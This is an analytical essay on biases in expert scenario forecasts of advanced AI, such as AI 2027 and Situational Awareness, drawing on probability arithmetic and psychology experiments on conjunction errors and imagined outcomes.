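# Biases in expert scenario forecasts of advanced AI and methods for grounding them in evidence

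## What a scenario forecast of advanced AI is and what counts as bias

A scenario forecast is a prediction told as a story, with dates for events and causal links between them. AI forecasters have written several since 2021. Most lead up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and then describe what follows. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025).

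Such forecasts raise three questions. First, which biases affect the people who write them, whether from how people in general think or from an employer, a funder, a career or a circle of colleagues? Second, which methods ground the forecasts by tying their claims to data, documents, comparable past cases or scored earlier forecasts that other people can check? Third, does bias in long-range technology forecasts shrink when organisers draw experts and sources from several sectors (companies, universities, government and civil society)? Errors in both directions count, since a government wastes effort if it prepares for AGI in 2028 and AGI arrives in 2045, and runs out of time if those dates are reversed.

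### How a story differs from a number

A probability forecast attaches a number to a question with a stated test for yes or no. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Language models drafted most of this review from the research organisation RAND, and the human authors checked it. A survey answer is a respondent's estimate in reply to somebody else's question, and the respondent doesn't have to describe how the outcome would come about. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median answer for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047.

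A story describes who acts, in what order, and why one event leads to the next, but it seldom says how likely those events are. A reader of AI 2027 cannot tell from the narrative alone whether its authors think that course of events has a one in five chance of happening or one in five hundred.

Planning scenarios can look just like scenario forecasts, but planners claim much less for them. Planners write several at once and look for strategies that work across the set, as the German institute Fraunhofer ISI explains in *Scenario Building*. They choose scenarios that are useful to decision-makers and may give little weight to likelihood. For example, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more to policymakers.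 Nobody can score such a set for accuracy, because the planners never said which scenario they expected.

An author whose prediction fails can always say it was only a scenario. A scenario can reasonably be treated as a forecast if its authors said, when they published it, that they found its course of events more likely than any other of similar detail.

### Four texts and what each claims to be

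Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) in August 2021 for a workshop on writing such vignettes, while he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with advanced AI. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on top of it, and so on. He described the result as the most realistic trajectory he could manage, and knew of no other that was as detailed and that he found clearly more plausible. He expected events to diverge from it, and asked anyone who held the divergence against his judgement to produce a vignette they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair test against other scenario writers, but it excludes vaguer forecasts, which might have served readers better.

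*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, sets out what he called the strategic picture of AGI. It is mostly argument, but it includes a dated forecast. Aschenbrenner reasoned that the computing power that goes into the leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms add about as much again, for a combined factor of ten every year. He added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that act on their own. Models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so he expected another jump of that size by 2027 and called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible". That phrase is hard to score because it excludes very little.

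AI 2027 appeared on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, using trend extrapolation, wargames and outside feedback. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 and splits into a "race" and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and say they aim for predictive accuracy, but grant that it depicts one of many possible futures. The slowdown ending has the weaker claim to be a prediction, because they reached the race ending by writing the story forward period by period, then added the slowdown ending to also depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

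CFG's *Advanced AI* (July 2025), by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) that differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how few developers control it. The team began with the 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. It discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and reworked these with about twenty outside experts. It considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, and CFG describes the scenarios as "not predictive". They are therefore planning scenarios, useful here mostly as a contrast.

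### Bias, noise and calibration

Suppose an event happens in 2035, and five people had forecast 2031, 2033, 2035, 2037 and 2039. Most of them were wrong, but their average is exactly right. This scatter between forecasts is called noise, and it averages out as independent forecasts are added. If the five had instead said 2026, 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2034, the scatter would be the same, but the average would be five years early. An error that leans in one direction across many forecasts is called bias, and adding more forecasters of the same kind does not remove it.

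Psychologists use a different standard, measuring bias in the laboratory as how far people depart from the rules of probability and rational choice. A forecaster who shows such a bias can still name the right year, because two errors may cancel out. So if experiments show that people reason badly in some respect, that is a reason to expect biased forecasts, but someone still has to check the forecasts themselves.

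A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% probability should happen. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, unless they claimed certainty.

Readers of AI 2027 have often needed to distinguish the modal year, which is the single most likely year for an event, from the median year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. The modal year is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that AGI will not arrive that year. The median year is 2030, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

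In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their page clarifying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had partly acknowledged this at the launch by subtitling his post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo 's 2021 story was instead labelled as a median, since he also posted it as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, though that title is loose because a plot, unlike a date, has no median. The difference between mode and median matters for any charge of bias. When the probabilities trail off slowly into later decades, a story set in its authors' modal year is set earlier than their median, and readers who take its date as the expected one will come away with a belief that the authors do not hold.

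### The biases at issue

Forecasters cannot avoid bias by doing without experts. Bolger and Wright argue in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future* that somebody has to use judgement unless the problem is routine and short-term and data are plentiful. The table lists the biases that matter most for AI scenarios and the direction in which each would plausibly shift a forecast date.

| Bias | What goes wrong | Plausible effect on an AI scenario |
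|---|---|---|
| Conjunction error | People judge a detailed combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. | Too much confidence in the whole story |
| Availability | People judge likely whatever they can easily recall or imagine. | Early after a striking new model, late after a public flop |
| Anchoring | People start from a number they have met and adjust too little. | A pull towards dates already in circulation |
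| Overconfidence | People set their ranges too narrow and their probabilities too near 0 or 1. | Too much precision, early or late |
| Confirmation | People look for, and believe more readily, evidence that fits their view. | Slow correction of any date |
| Desirability | People give higher odds to outcomes they want. | Early among enthusiasts, late among those who dread AGI |
| Status quo | People expect the future to resemble the present too closely. | Late |
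| Selection by belief | A group recruits or attracts people who already share a view. | A lean towards that view, even if every member reasons well |

The standard classification of biases in technology forecasting comes from Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni (2020), in *Expert biases in technology foresight*. They reviewed the psychological literature to work out where in a foresight exercise (an organised attempt to think through possible futures) each bias is likely to do damage. Vassali, Janissek-Muniz and Borges (2022) list the eight biases in this classification in *Os vieses da cognição humana no estudo do foresight*, a Brazilian review of ten such studies. Anchoring and desirability are in the table above. Framing means that two equally legitimate descriptions of a task produce different judgements. Advocacy bias leads experts to talk up an option that competes for resources, sometimes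 out of sincere belief. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how much time and money a result will take. False consensus makes people overestimate how many others share their attitude, and so how many will adopt a technology. Hindsight bias leads experts who think they "knew it all along" to miss weak signs of failure. Advice-taking bias is the reluctance of people in power to listen to others.

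Sorting biases by phase also works well for a written AI scenario. Framing bias enters when someone words the question, and selection bias when someone picks the contributors. Anchoring, desirability bias and the planning fallacy affect the dates, while conjunction error and availability bias affect the plot. Confirmation bias and advice-taking bias affect what the authors decide to change after reviewers object.

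The classification is itself skewed towards biases that produce optimism, however. Desirability, advocacy, the planning fallacy and false consensus all make a technology look nearer or more successful than it will be, which fits a literature about experts who assess technologies they like. Status quo bias is not among the eight. Anyone who applied the list mechanically to AI would therefore look for, and find, reasons why forecasts come too early. The paper is also a review with examples of where distortion may occur, so it offers hypotheses about AI forecasters but no measurements of them. Bonaccorsi and colleagues propose three broad remedies, which they call diversity, negation and abstraction, and prefer these to techniques that target a single bias.

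*Seeing the future through colored glasses* instead sorts twenty-five heuristics and biases into those that affect the information people collect, those that arise in groups, and those that fix attention on a desired outcome. The exact list matters less than a gap in the research that Schirrmeister, Göhring and Warnke (2020) point out in *Psychological biases and heuristics in the context of foresight and scenario processes*. Some researchers study whether writing scenarios corrects bias without examining the biases that affect people as they write them.

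### Money, career and community

Institutional bias comes from a forecaster's position, most obviously from financial interests. Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays, after OpenAI had dismissed him, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. The fund gives him a financial stake in other people believing that AGI is near. But someone who already believed this would also have reason to start such a fund, so the stake alone cannot show whether the belief or the financial interest came first.

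Career incentives can bias forecasts in more than one direction. Sarma and colleagues note that much of the evidence on how far AI already speeds up AI research comes from researchers at the leading companies, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. A scientist whose reputation rests on a rival approach has an incentive to downplay it.

The influence of community is harder to see from outside because it works through who reads whose drafts. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story and co-wrote AI 2027. He and Lifland also advised CFG, which had excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep its expert panel independent of commercial interests. The RAND paper thanks Kokotajlo for feedback, but it also thanks Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to transform the economy slowly. These ties are not improper in a small field, but they make the four documents less independent of one another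 than they appear.

### Why bias is hard to prove here

The obvious way to show that forecasters lean early or late is to compare many forecasts with what happened. Nobody can do that yet for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. Such comparisons are rare even in ordinary technology foresight. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) made one for an exercise on medical devices. They found both false alarms and missed developments, and suggested that the experts' biases explained them. That may be right, but bad luck could also explain a handful of misses from one panel.

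Bad luck, rather than bias, can also plausibly explain a missed AI date. The invented forecaster above, who gave a 20% chance of AGI arriving in 2027, should expect that year to pass without AGI four times out of five. Asking more people does not solve the problem, because even a thousand forecasts of AGI's arrival can be checked against only one outcome. A single surprise, such as a war over chip factories, could make them all wrong in the same direction.

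The smaller predictions inside a story resolve sooner. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 story had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, when it actually happened in late 2022. Even an author known for short timelines can predict a particular event too late. But the events in a story are chosen to fit together, so twenty of them provide much less information than twenty unrelated forecasts would.

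A forecast of AGI by 2025 has already failed, but a forecast of AGI in 2060 cannot be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. Any list of failed AGI dates compiled before then will therefore contain only dates that were too early, even if most forecasters turn out to have been decades too late.

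## The arithmetic of detailed stories and of pooled sources

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but the rules of probability limit how likely a detailed story can be and determine how much error remains after averaging many people's forecasts.

### What each added step costs

In a hypothetical story with ten steps, each step has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first two both happen is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The whole story will probably fail, even though each step is likely once the earlier ones have happened. With thirty such steps, the chance would be about 4%. Under the conjunction rule, a combination of events is never more likely than any one of them, and every further event that isn't certain makes the combination less likely.

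The rule does not require the steps to be independent, because each 90% already takes the earlier steps into account. The product depends heavily on these conditional chances. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supposed that the story needs eight unlikely steps to happen. He gave each a 5% chance, treated them as independent for simplicity, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. But some of these steps would make others more likely. For example, an AI that outperforms the best programmers would probably help to build one that outperforms the best AI researchers. If each of the eight steps had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the product would be 0.4%. At 80% it would be 17%, more than four billion times Marcus's figure.

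A low probability for the story also doesn't imply a low probability for its outcome. AGI could arrive in 2027 by a route that AI 2027 never mentions, so the chance of AGI that year is at least as high as the story's and could be far higher. Marcus's product is an upper limit on the outcome's probability only if every route to the outcome passes through all eight steps. Kokotajlo accepts the rule, and told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the probability of literally this scenario is "extremely small", but that he expects what happens to broadly resemble the story.

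### Why a chain of likely steps runs early

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that choosing the most plausible next step each time, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors did, leads to the planning fallacy. A war or strict regulation can slow AI down more than a hardware breakthrough can speed it up. But any particular war is unlikely, so a forecaster who works this way leaves it out, along with every other unlikely delay.

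A story can give every step its most likely duration and still be unlikely to unfold that quickly. Suppose five steps must follow one another, and each takes 3 months with a 20% chance, 6 months with 50%, 18 months with 20% and 36 months with 10%. A writer who allows 6 months for each step gets a total of 30 months. But the average step takes 10.8 months, so the average total is 54 months. If the durations are independent, the chance of finishing within 30 months is only about 17%.

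This depends on long delays being more likely than equally large accelerations. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development might dispute that for the later steps, where the duration judged most likely could be too long.

### Why readers believe the fuller story

Readers often become more convinced as a story gets longer, which violates the conjunction rule. Experiments have repeatedly found this error in small problems, possibly because details supply causes. A reader who doubts that a government would let an AI company cut corners on safety may accept it once the story has a rival power steal the company's model. The theft makes the decision easier to understand, but it's also one more event that might not happen.

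In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Scott Alexander told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he and his co-authors wanted to show the stages between today's chatbots and AGI and to make the ending "feel earned". This is a good standard for fiction, but it means that how plausible readers find the scenario depends partly on how well Alexander writes.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), proposed a more general account of how descriptions affect judgement. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not directly to the events. A person weighs the support for a hypothesis A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, against the support for its alternative B:

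judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Naming the parts of an event tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose a reader's support for "AGI by 2035" is 4 and their support for "no AGI by 2035" is 6, which gives a judged probability of 40%. An enthusiast then lists ways AGI might arrive, such as larger models, better algorithms and automated AI research. The reader learns no new facts about AI, but their support for "AGI by 2035" rises to 6 and the judged probability rises to 50%. If a sceptic had instead listed causes of delay, such as chip shortages, regulation, war and a collapse in investment, also without giving the reader new facts, support for "no AGI by 2035" might have risen from 6 to 10, and the judged probability of AGI would have fallen to 29%.

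Tversky and Koehler report that experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions. When people judge several parts of an event separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. The effect is weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. So it may help to ask a reader how many of a hundred similar AI projects would succeed rather than how likely this one is to.

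Support theory applies to dividing an event into alternatives, such as several routes to AGI, any of which would be enough. The conjunction rule applies to adding details to a single route, all of which must hold. A scenario forecast can make AGI by an early date seem more likely by describing a route to it, even though each added detail makes that route less likely.

Readers may still have reason to take the story into account, because their first estimate may have been too low if they couldn't think of any route to the outcome. Kokotajlo defended detailed scenarios to Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, by saying that someone who writes a possibility out in full may find that every step makes sense, or may find plot holes that they can't repair. That seems right to me for the writer, but support theory predicts that readers will raise their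 estimates whether or not a higher estimate is justified.

One remedy is to describe the alternatives in equal detail. Kokotajlo told Sun that he wanted other people to write scenarios too, so that readers would see a tree of possible futures instead of one. A contest for such scenarios drew about 15 entries, most of which he thought were poor.

### When a story survives its own mistakes

A story can be useful even if most of its details turn out wrong, provided the errors do not compound. If each step in the ten-step example has a 90% chance of coming true regardless of the others, all ten come true only 35% of the time, but on average nine do. If instead any failure prevents all later steps, an average of only 5.9 come true. For a thirty-step story, the averages are 27 and 8.6.

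Kokotajlo's 2021 story contains examples of both. He expected AI assistants to develop from systems trained to play Diplomacy, the negotiation board game. As he told Collier, developers instead trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research, but assistants still arrived at about the time he had forecast. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026. He now thinks he was basically wrong about the propaganda, and the split did not happen either.

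The claims in that story also became less accurate as it went on. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) rates 7 of 9 claims about 2022 as totally correct, but only 7 of 16 about 2024. This decline is consistent with compounding errors, but claims about a more distant year are harder to get right even when they don't depend on one another.

A delay affects the rest of a scenario differently from an outright failure. Marcus argues that if useful AI research agents arrive late, everything after them in AI 2027 moves back as well. The dates would then be wrong, but the order of events might still hold. A government could use such a story to decide what to prepare for, but not when.

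### How much pooling reduces scatter

An organiser who distrusts any single story can ask many forecasters for a date and average their answers. This helps less if the forecasters make the same mistakes.

Suppose n forecasts each have variance s², which measures how widely a forecast scatters around its own long-run average, and each pair of forecasts has correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors of two forecasters are unrelated, and 1 means that they move together exactly. The variance of the sum contains n terms of s², one for each forecaster, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Averaging divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

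variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. The table gives the variance of the average, in squared years, for invented forecasters with s = 10 years.

| Number of forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| 20 | 5 | 24 | 52.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 20.1 | 50.1 |

With r = 0.5, the variance with twenty forecasters is 52.5, compared with 5 if their errors were unrelated. The typical deviation is therefore about 7.2 years instead of 2.2, and adding another 980 forecasters would hardly reduce it.

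Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express this as an equivalent number of independent sources. The twenty correlated forecasters provide as much information as 1.9 independent ones, and adding more forecasters with the same correlation could never raise that number above two. A newspaper report on the view of "twenty experts" may therefore contain little more information than a report on the views of two independent experts.

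Forecasters who read the same announcements, benchmark results and drafts make correlated errors. Cooke and Kallen measured this correlation in one panel by checking whether each expert's median estimate was too high or too low on questions with known answers. All the experts' errors were positively correlated. The same check would work on short-term questions about AI.

A correlated error averages out over many questions and a bias does not, but the two look identical on a single question, such as when AGI will arrive.

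### Combining sectors with different biases

To include bias, square the average bias and add it to the variance. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, gives the general version:

expected squared error = (average bias)² + variance of the average

If the twenty correlated forecasters are all biased six years too early, the expected squared error of their average is 36 + 52.5 = 88.5, only slightly better than the 100 expected from a single unbiased forecaster with the same scatter. If their errors became uncorrelated, the total would fall to 41, of which 36 would come from bias.

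The benefit of recruiting forecasters from several sectors depends on each sector's bias. Suppose company forecasters have a bias of −6 years, government forecasters +2 and university forecasters +1. With equal weights, the average bias is −1, so the squared bias falls from 36 for companies alone to 1 for the mixture. University forecasters alone would have done equally well on bias, but the organiser would have had to know in advance that they were the least biased group.

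If all three sectors instead have a bias of −6 years, perhaps because they all rely on the same mistaken trend, averaging them leaves the bias at −6. The average may still vary less if errors are less correlated across sectors than within them, but it will vary around a date that is six years too early.

Mixing sectors can also increase the error. Suppose an organiser replaces ten of twenty unbiased forecasters with people from another sector whose bias is −6. The average bias becomes −3, which adds 9 to the expected squared error. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 both within and between sectors, the total rises from 52.5 to 61.5. The replacement would reduce the total only if the correlation between sectors were below about 0.32, because the reduction in scatter would then outweigh the added bias.

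The case for mixing sectors therefore depends on how large each sector's bias is and how strongly the errors of different sectors are correlated, neither of which can be derived from the formula. Researchers have measured some differences between sectors, but nobody knows which sector, if any, is unbiased about AGI.

### What the diversity prediction theorem leaves open

People who favour diverse panels often cite a result that Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. For any set of numerical forecasts and any true value:

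crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the forecasts

Here the crowd's forecast is the unweighted average of the individual forecasts, and the variance is their average squared distance from it. This variance measures how much people disagree on one occasion, unlike the variance in the pooling formula, which measures how much their average would change from one occasion to another.

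Suppose three people forecast an event for 2030, 2036 and 2042, and it happens in 2038. Their average forecast is 2036, so the crowd's squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 64, 4 and 16, which average 28, and the variance of the forecasts is 24. Subtracting the variance from the average individual error gives the crowd's error, 28 − 24 = 4, in line with the theorem.

The theorem guarantees that the average forecast's squared error is no larger than the expected squared error of a forecaster picked at random. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) notes that this advantage holds for many other measures of error, provided they are strictly convex, which roughly means that each further year of error adds more to the penalty than the last. It can fail under other measures. For example, if two people forecast 2030 and 2040, the event happens in 2030, and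 only an exact hit counts, their average of 2035 misses, while picking one of them at random would succeed half the time.

Adding a forecaster can increase both the crowd's diversity and its error, because a new forecast changes both terms on the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose a fourth person joins the three above and forecasts 2060. The variance rises from 24 to 126, but the average individual squared error rises from 28 to 142. The crowd's forecast moves to 2042, and its squared error rises from 4 to 16. If the fourth person had forecast 2044 instead, the variance would have risen only to 30, but the crowd's average would have been exactly right. The 2044 forecast helps because its error offsets the others' early lean, even though it adds far less diversity than the 2060 forecast.

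*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes a related criticism, that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem, while granting that diversity matters. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects that Page has only rearranged the standard decomposition of error into bias and variance. I think both criticisms are fair. The equation is true of every panel, even a terrible one, so an organiser can't use it to decide whom to invite. The organiser can measure today how much a panel disagrees about when AGI will arrive, but needs the true date to calculate the average individual error.

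## Experiments on how scenarios change judgement

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters obey the conjunction rule when a forecast includes a possible cause of the predicted event. They recruited 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts who worked for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would completely suspend diplomatic relations, both in 1983.

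Tversky and Kahneman (1983) report that the first group's average answer was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%. These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average. The forecasters therefore rated a break that followed an invasion as more than three times as likely as a break for any reason. The two groups' answers can't both be right, although no forecaster contradicted himself, since each saw only one version of the question.

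A second pair of questions gave a smaller gap. Forecasters who read only about a 30% fall in American oil consumption gave it a probability of 0.22%, while those who read about the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices gave the combination 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, whom they asked about disasters in 1983. Students who considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people gave it a probability of 2.2%, while those who considered a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood gave 3.1%.

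The factor of three from the first question does not apply directly to AGI. Both estimates were below 1%, and a reader who already gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance can't triple that estimate because it would exceed 100%. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce the error, so their results are good evidence that people make it but don't reliably show how often.

### Why a cause persuades

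Detail makes a scenario seem more probable when it helps explain an event than when it is unrelated. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random from the men of British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option can't be more probable, but 58% of the students chose it. When the second option was instead that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr G., was over 55, only 29% of another 90 students chose it. This version was just as detailed, but Mr G.'s age doesn't help explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

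Adding a motive has a similar effect. Another 171 students read about a meek, secretive dealer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by likelihood. When one of these was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the killing came with a motive, to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. The version with the motive is less likely, because he might have killed the employee for some other reason, such as revenge.

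Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive or cause tends to have this effect if it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely on its own, and would not have occurred to people unprompted. The last condition may explain why the oil question showed a smaller gap, since anyone who thinks of a large fall in oil consumption will probably think of high prices without help. If the same holds for AI scenarios, mentioning that companies will build larger data centres will have little effect, because most readers already expect it. Supplying a cause they hadn't thought of will have more.

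### The objection from wording

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of these biases can be "made to disappear" if experimenters ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Jason Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* lists the three biases at the centre of the dispute as the conjunction error, overconfidence and the neglect of base rates. Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach, but much less with his attempt to refute the earlier findings.

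Tversky and Kahneman's own data support a good part of the objection. In another version of the health survey, they asked some students to estimate what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. They asked other students for the same estimates as counts out of 100 men. They also varied whether students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The table gives the share of students who gave a higher estimate for the combination than for heart attacks alone.

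| How students answered | Without estimating age first | After estimating age |
|---|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% | 31% |
| As counts out of 100 men | 25% | 11% |

Statistical training also helped. Among 62 advanced students who had taken at least one statistics course, 28% made the error on the version that 65% of beginners got wrong. Small changes in wording can remove most of the error, though a quarter of the students still made it when counting men.

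Two results from Tversky and Kahneman count against a different objection, that people understand probability well enough but misread the question. They might, for example, take "over 55 and has had a heart attack" to mean "has had a heart attack, given that he is over 55". When a new group was asked that second question, the average answer was 59%, well above the 45% that students who made the error had given for the combination. Students also made the error in a bet that never mentioned probability. They chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up within 20 rolls of a die. One sequence was the same as another with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which had a more natural-looking share of green.

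These checks make misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. The frequency result is harder to apply outside the laboratory, because it holds for people who see both questions. The forecasters in Istanbul saw only one, and someone reading a scenario likewise sees the full story without the bare outcome to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman thought such one-version tests might be closer to everyday reasoning for this reason, and noted that even a sophisticated judge would struggle to avoid the error in them. Frequencies also suit a survey of 100 men more naturally than a forecast about a single future.

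Readers can more easily use the other remedy, which is to estimate the probability of the added event separately. For example, a reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that a foreign government will steal a leading AI model by 2028 can't consistently give more than 30% to any story in which such a theft sets off an arms race.

### Imagining an outcome as if it were true

In other experiments, people imagined a single outcome instead of comparing a short description with a longer one. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two of these. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either that Jimmy Carter won or that Gerald Ford did. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than the others did. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college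 football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season.

However, the two groups' predictions of how many matches the team would win and lose did not show the same effect. Perhaps imagining a success changes people's expectations of the event they pictured more than it changes their numerical estimates. If the same is true of AI scenarios, a reader might come to expect AGI without changing their estimate of how fast computing power grows. But one missing effect among 93 students is not enough evidence to draw that conclusion.

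Carroll compared people who imagined opposite outcomes, so his design can't show whether one group's estimates rose or the other's fell. Edward Hirt and a co-author summarise later studies that included a control group with no imagining task. In these studies, people who imagined or explained a hypothetical outcome consistently judged it more likely than the control group did.

Carroll attributed this effect to availability, since the task had made the outcome easier to picture. As support, he found that students who also had to explain the outcome gave the same predictions as those who only imagined it. This seems to conflict with the heart attack experiment, where the causal link mattered a great deal, but someone who pictures Carter winning has probably already pictured some reasons for it.

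In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed the evidence and argued that explaining or imagining an outcome raises people's confidence in it mainly because they temporarily assume it is true, rather than because of availability. He reasoned that they then see how well the outcome accounts for the evidence. They frame the problem around it, judge the evidence in its light and look for information that bears on it, while neglecting alternatives that deserve as much attention. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

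Writing a scenario forecast requires the author to treat the story as true, especially if the author takes each year's events as given before writing the next, as Kokotajlo did in 2021. If Koehler is right, this method would raise the author's confidence in the plot even if every step had been a toss-up between two equally good continuations. The experiments lasted minutes and used students, while scenario authors spend months on a story and get criticism from outsiders who never assumed it was true, which may reduce the effect. But an author who has worked on a story for a year has also assumed it was true far more often than a student who pictured one election, which could strengthen it.

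A scenario may make readers more confident in an event even if they don't imagine it themselves. Tešić and Hahn, who study how explanations affect belief, write that research has consistently found people more confident in an event after someone explains it, and that people find some kinds of explanation, such as simple ones, easier to believe.

### When experts imagine many futures

If people believe too strongly in one imagined future, an obvious remedy is to have them imagine several. Consultants sell scenario exercises to companies as a cure for overconfidence on roughly this basis. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who recorded and scored political experts' predictions for two decades, tried the exercises on some of those experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

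Tetlock had experts think through how Canada might break up and, in a separate exercise, how the Japanese economy might develop. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account on Econlib (2006), the probabilities the experts gave to all the possible outcomes at first added up to about 100%, as they should. The experts then explored increasingly specific futures, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta considers closer ties with the United States. Afterwards, the probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average. The experts had found each future more believable as they worked on it, and they hadn't lowered the probabilities of the others enough to compensate.

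The scenario exercises did not affect all experts equally. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who fit events into one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily criticise their own. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* explains that the exercises inflated their probabilities more than those of hedgehogs. The effect was also larger for specialists than for experts from other fields, and larger for futures that involved change than for futures in which things stayed as they were. It increased when the scenarios were more detailed. Caplan reports that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most susceptible.

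Hedgehogs seem to have escaped this effect because they dismissed the stranger futures out of hand. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar pattern in experts' judgements about the past. Experts with strong theoretical commitments and a liking for settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Such stubbornness generally makes for poor forecasts, but it gives some protection against being swayed by a persuasive story.

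Tetlock found the largest distortion among people who know the subject well and take unusual possibilities seriously. This is awkward for organisers of AI scenarios, who would naturally recruit such people.

Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100% does not fully solve the problem. Suppose an expert starts with 70% for no major change, 20% for one kind of upheaval and 10% for another. After a scenario exercise she gives them 78%, 45% and 35%, which add up to 158%. Rescaling turns these into about 49%, 28% and 22%, so her probability of no major change has fallen from 70% to 49%, although she has learned no new facts. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency to his experts, hedgehogs tended to return to their original probabilities, while foxes tended to move towards the proportions that came out of the exercise, which in this example would put a fox near 49%.

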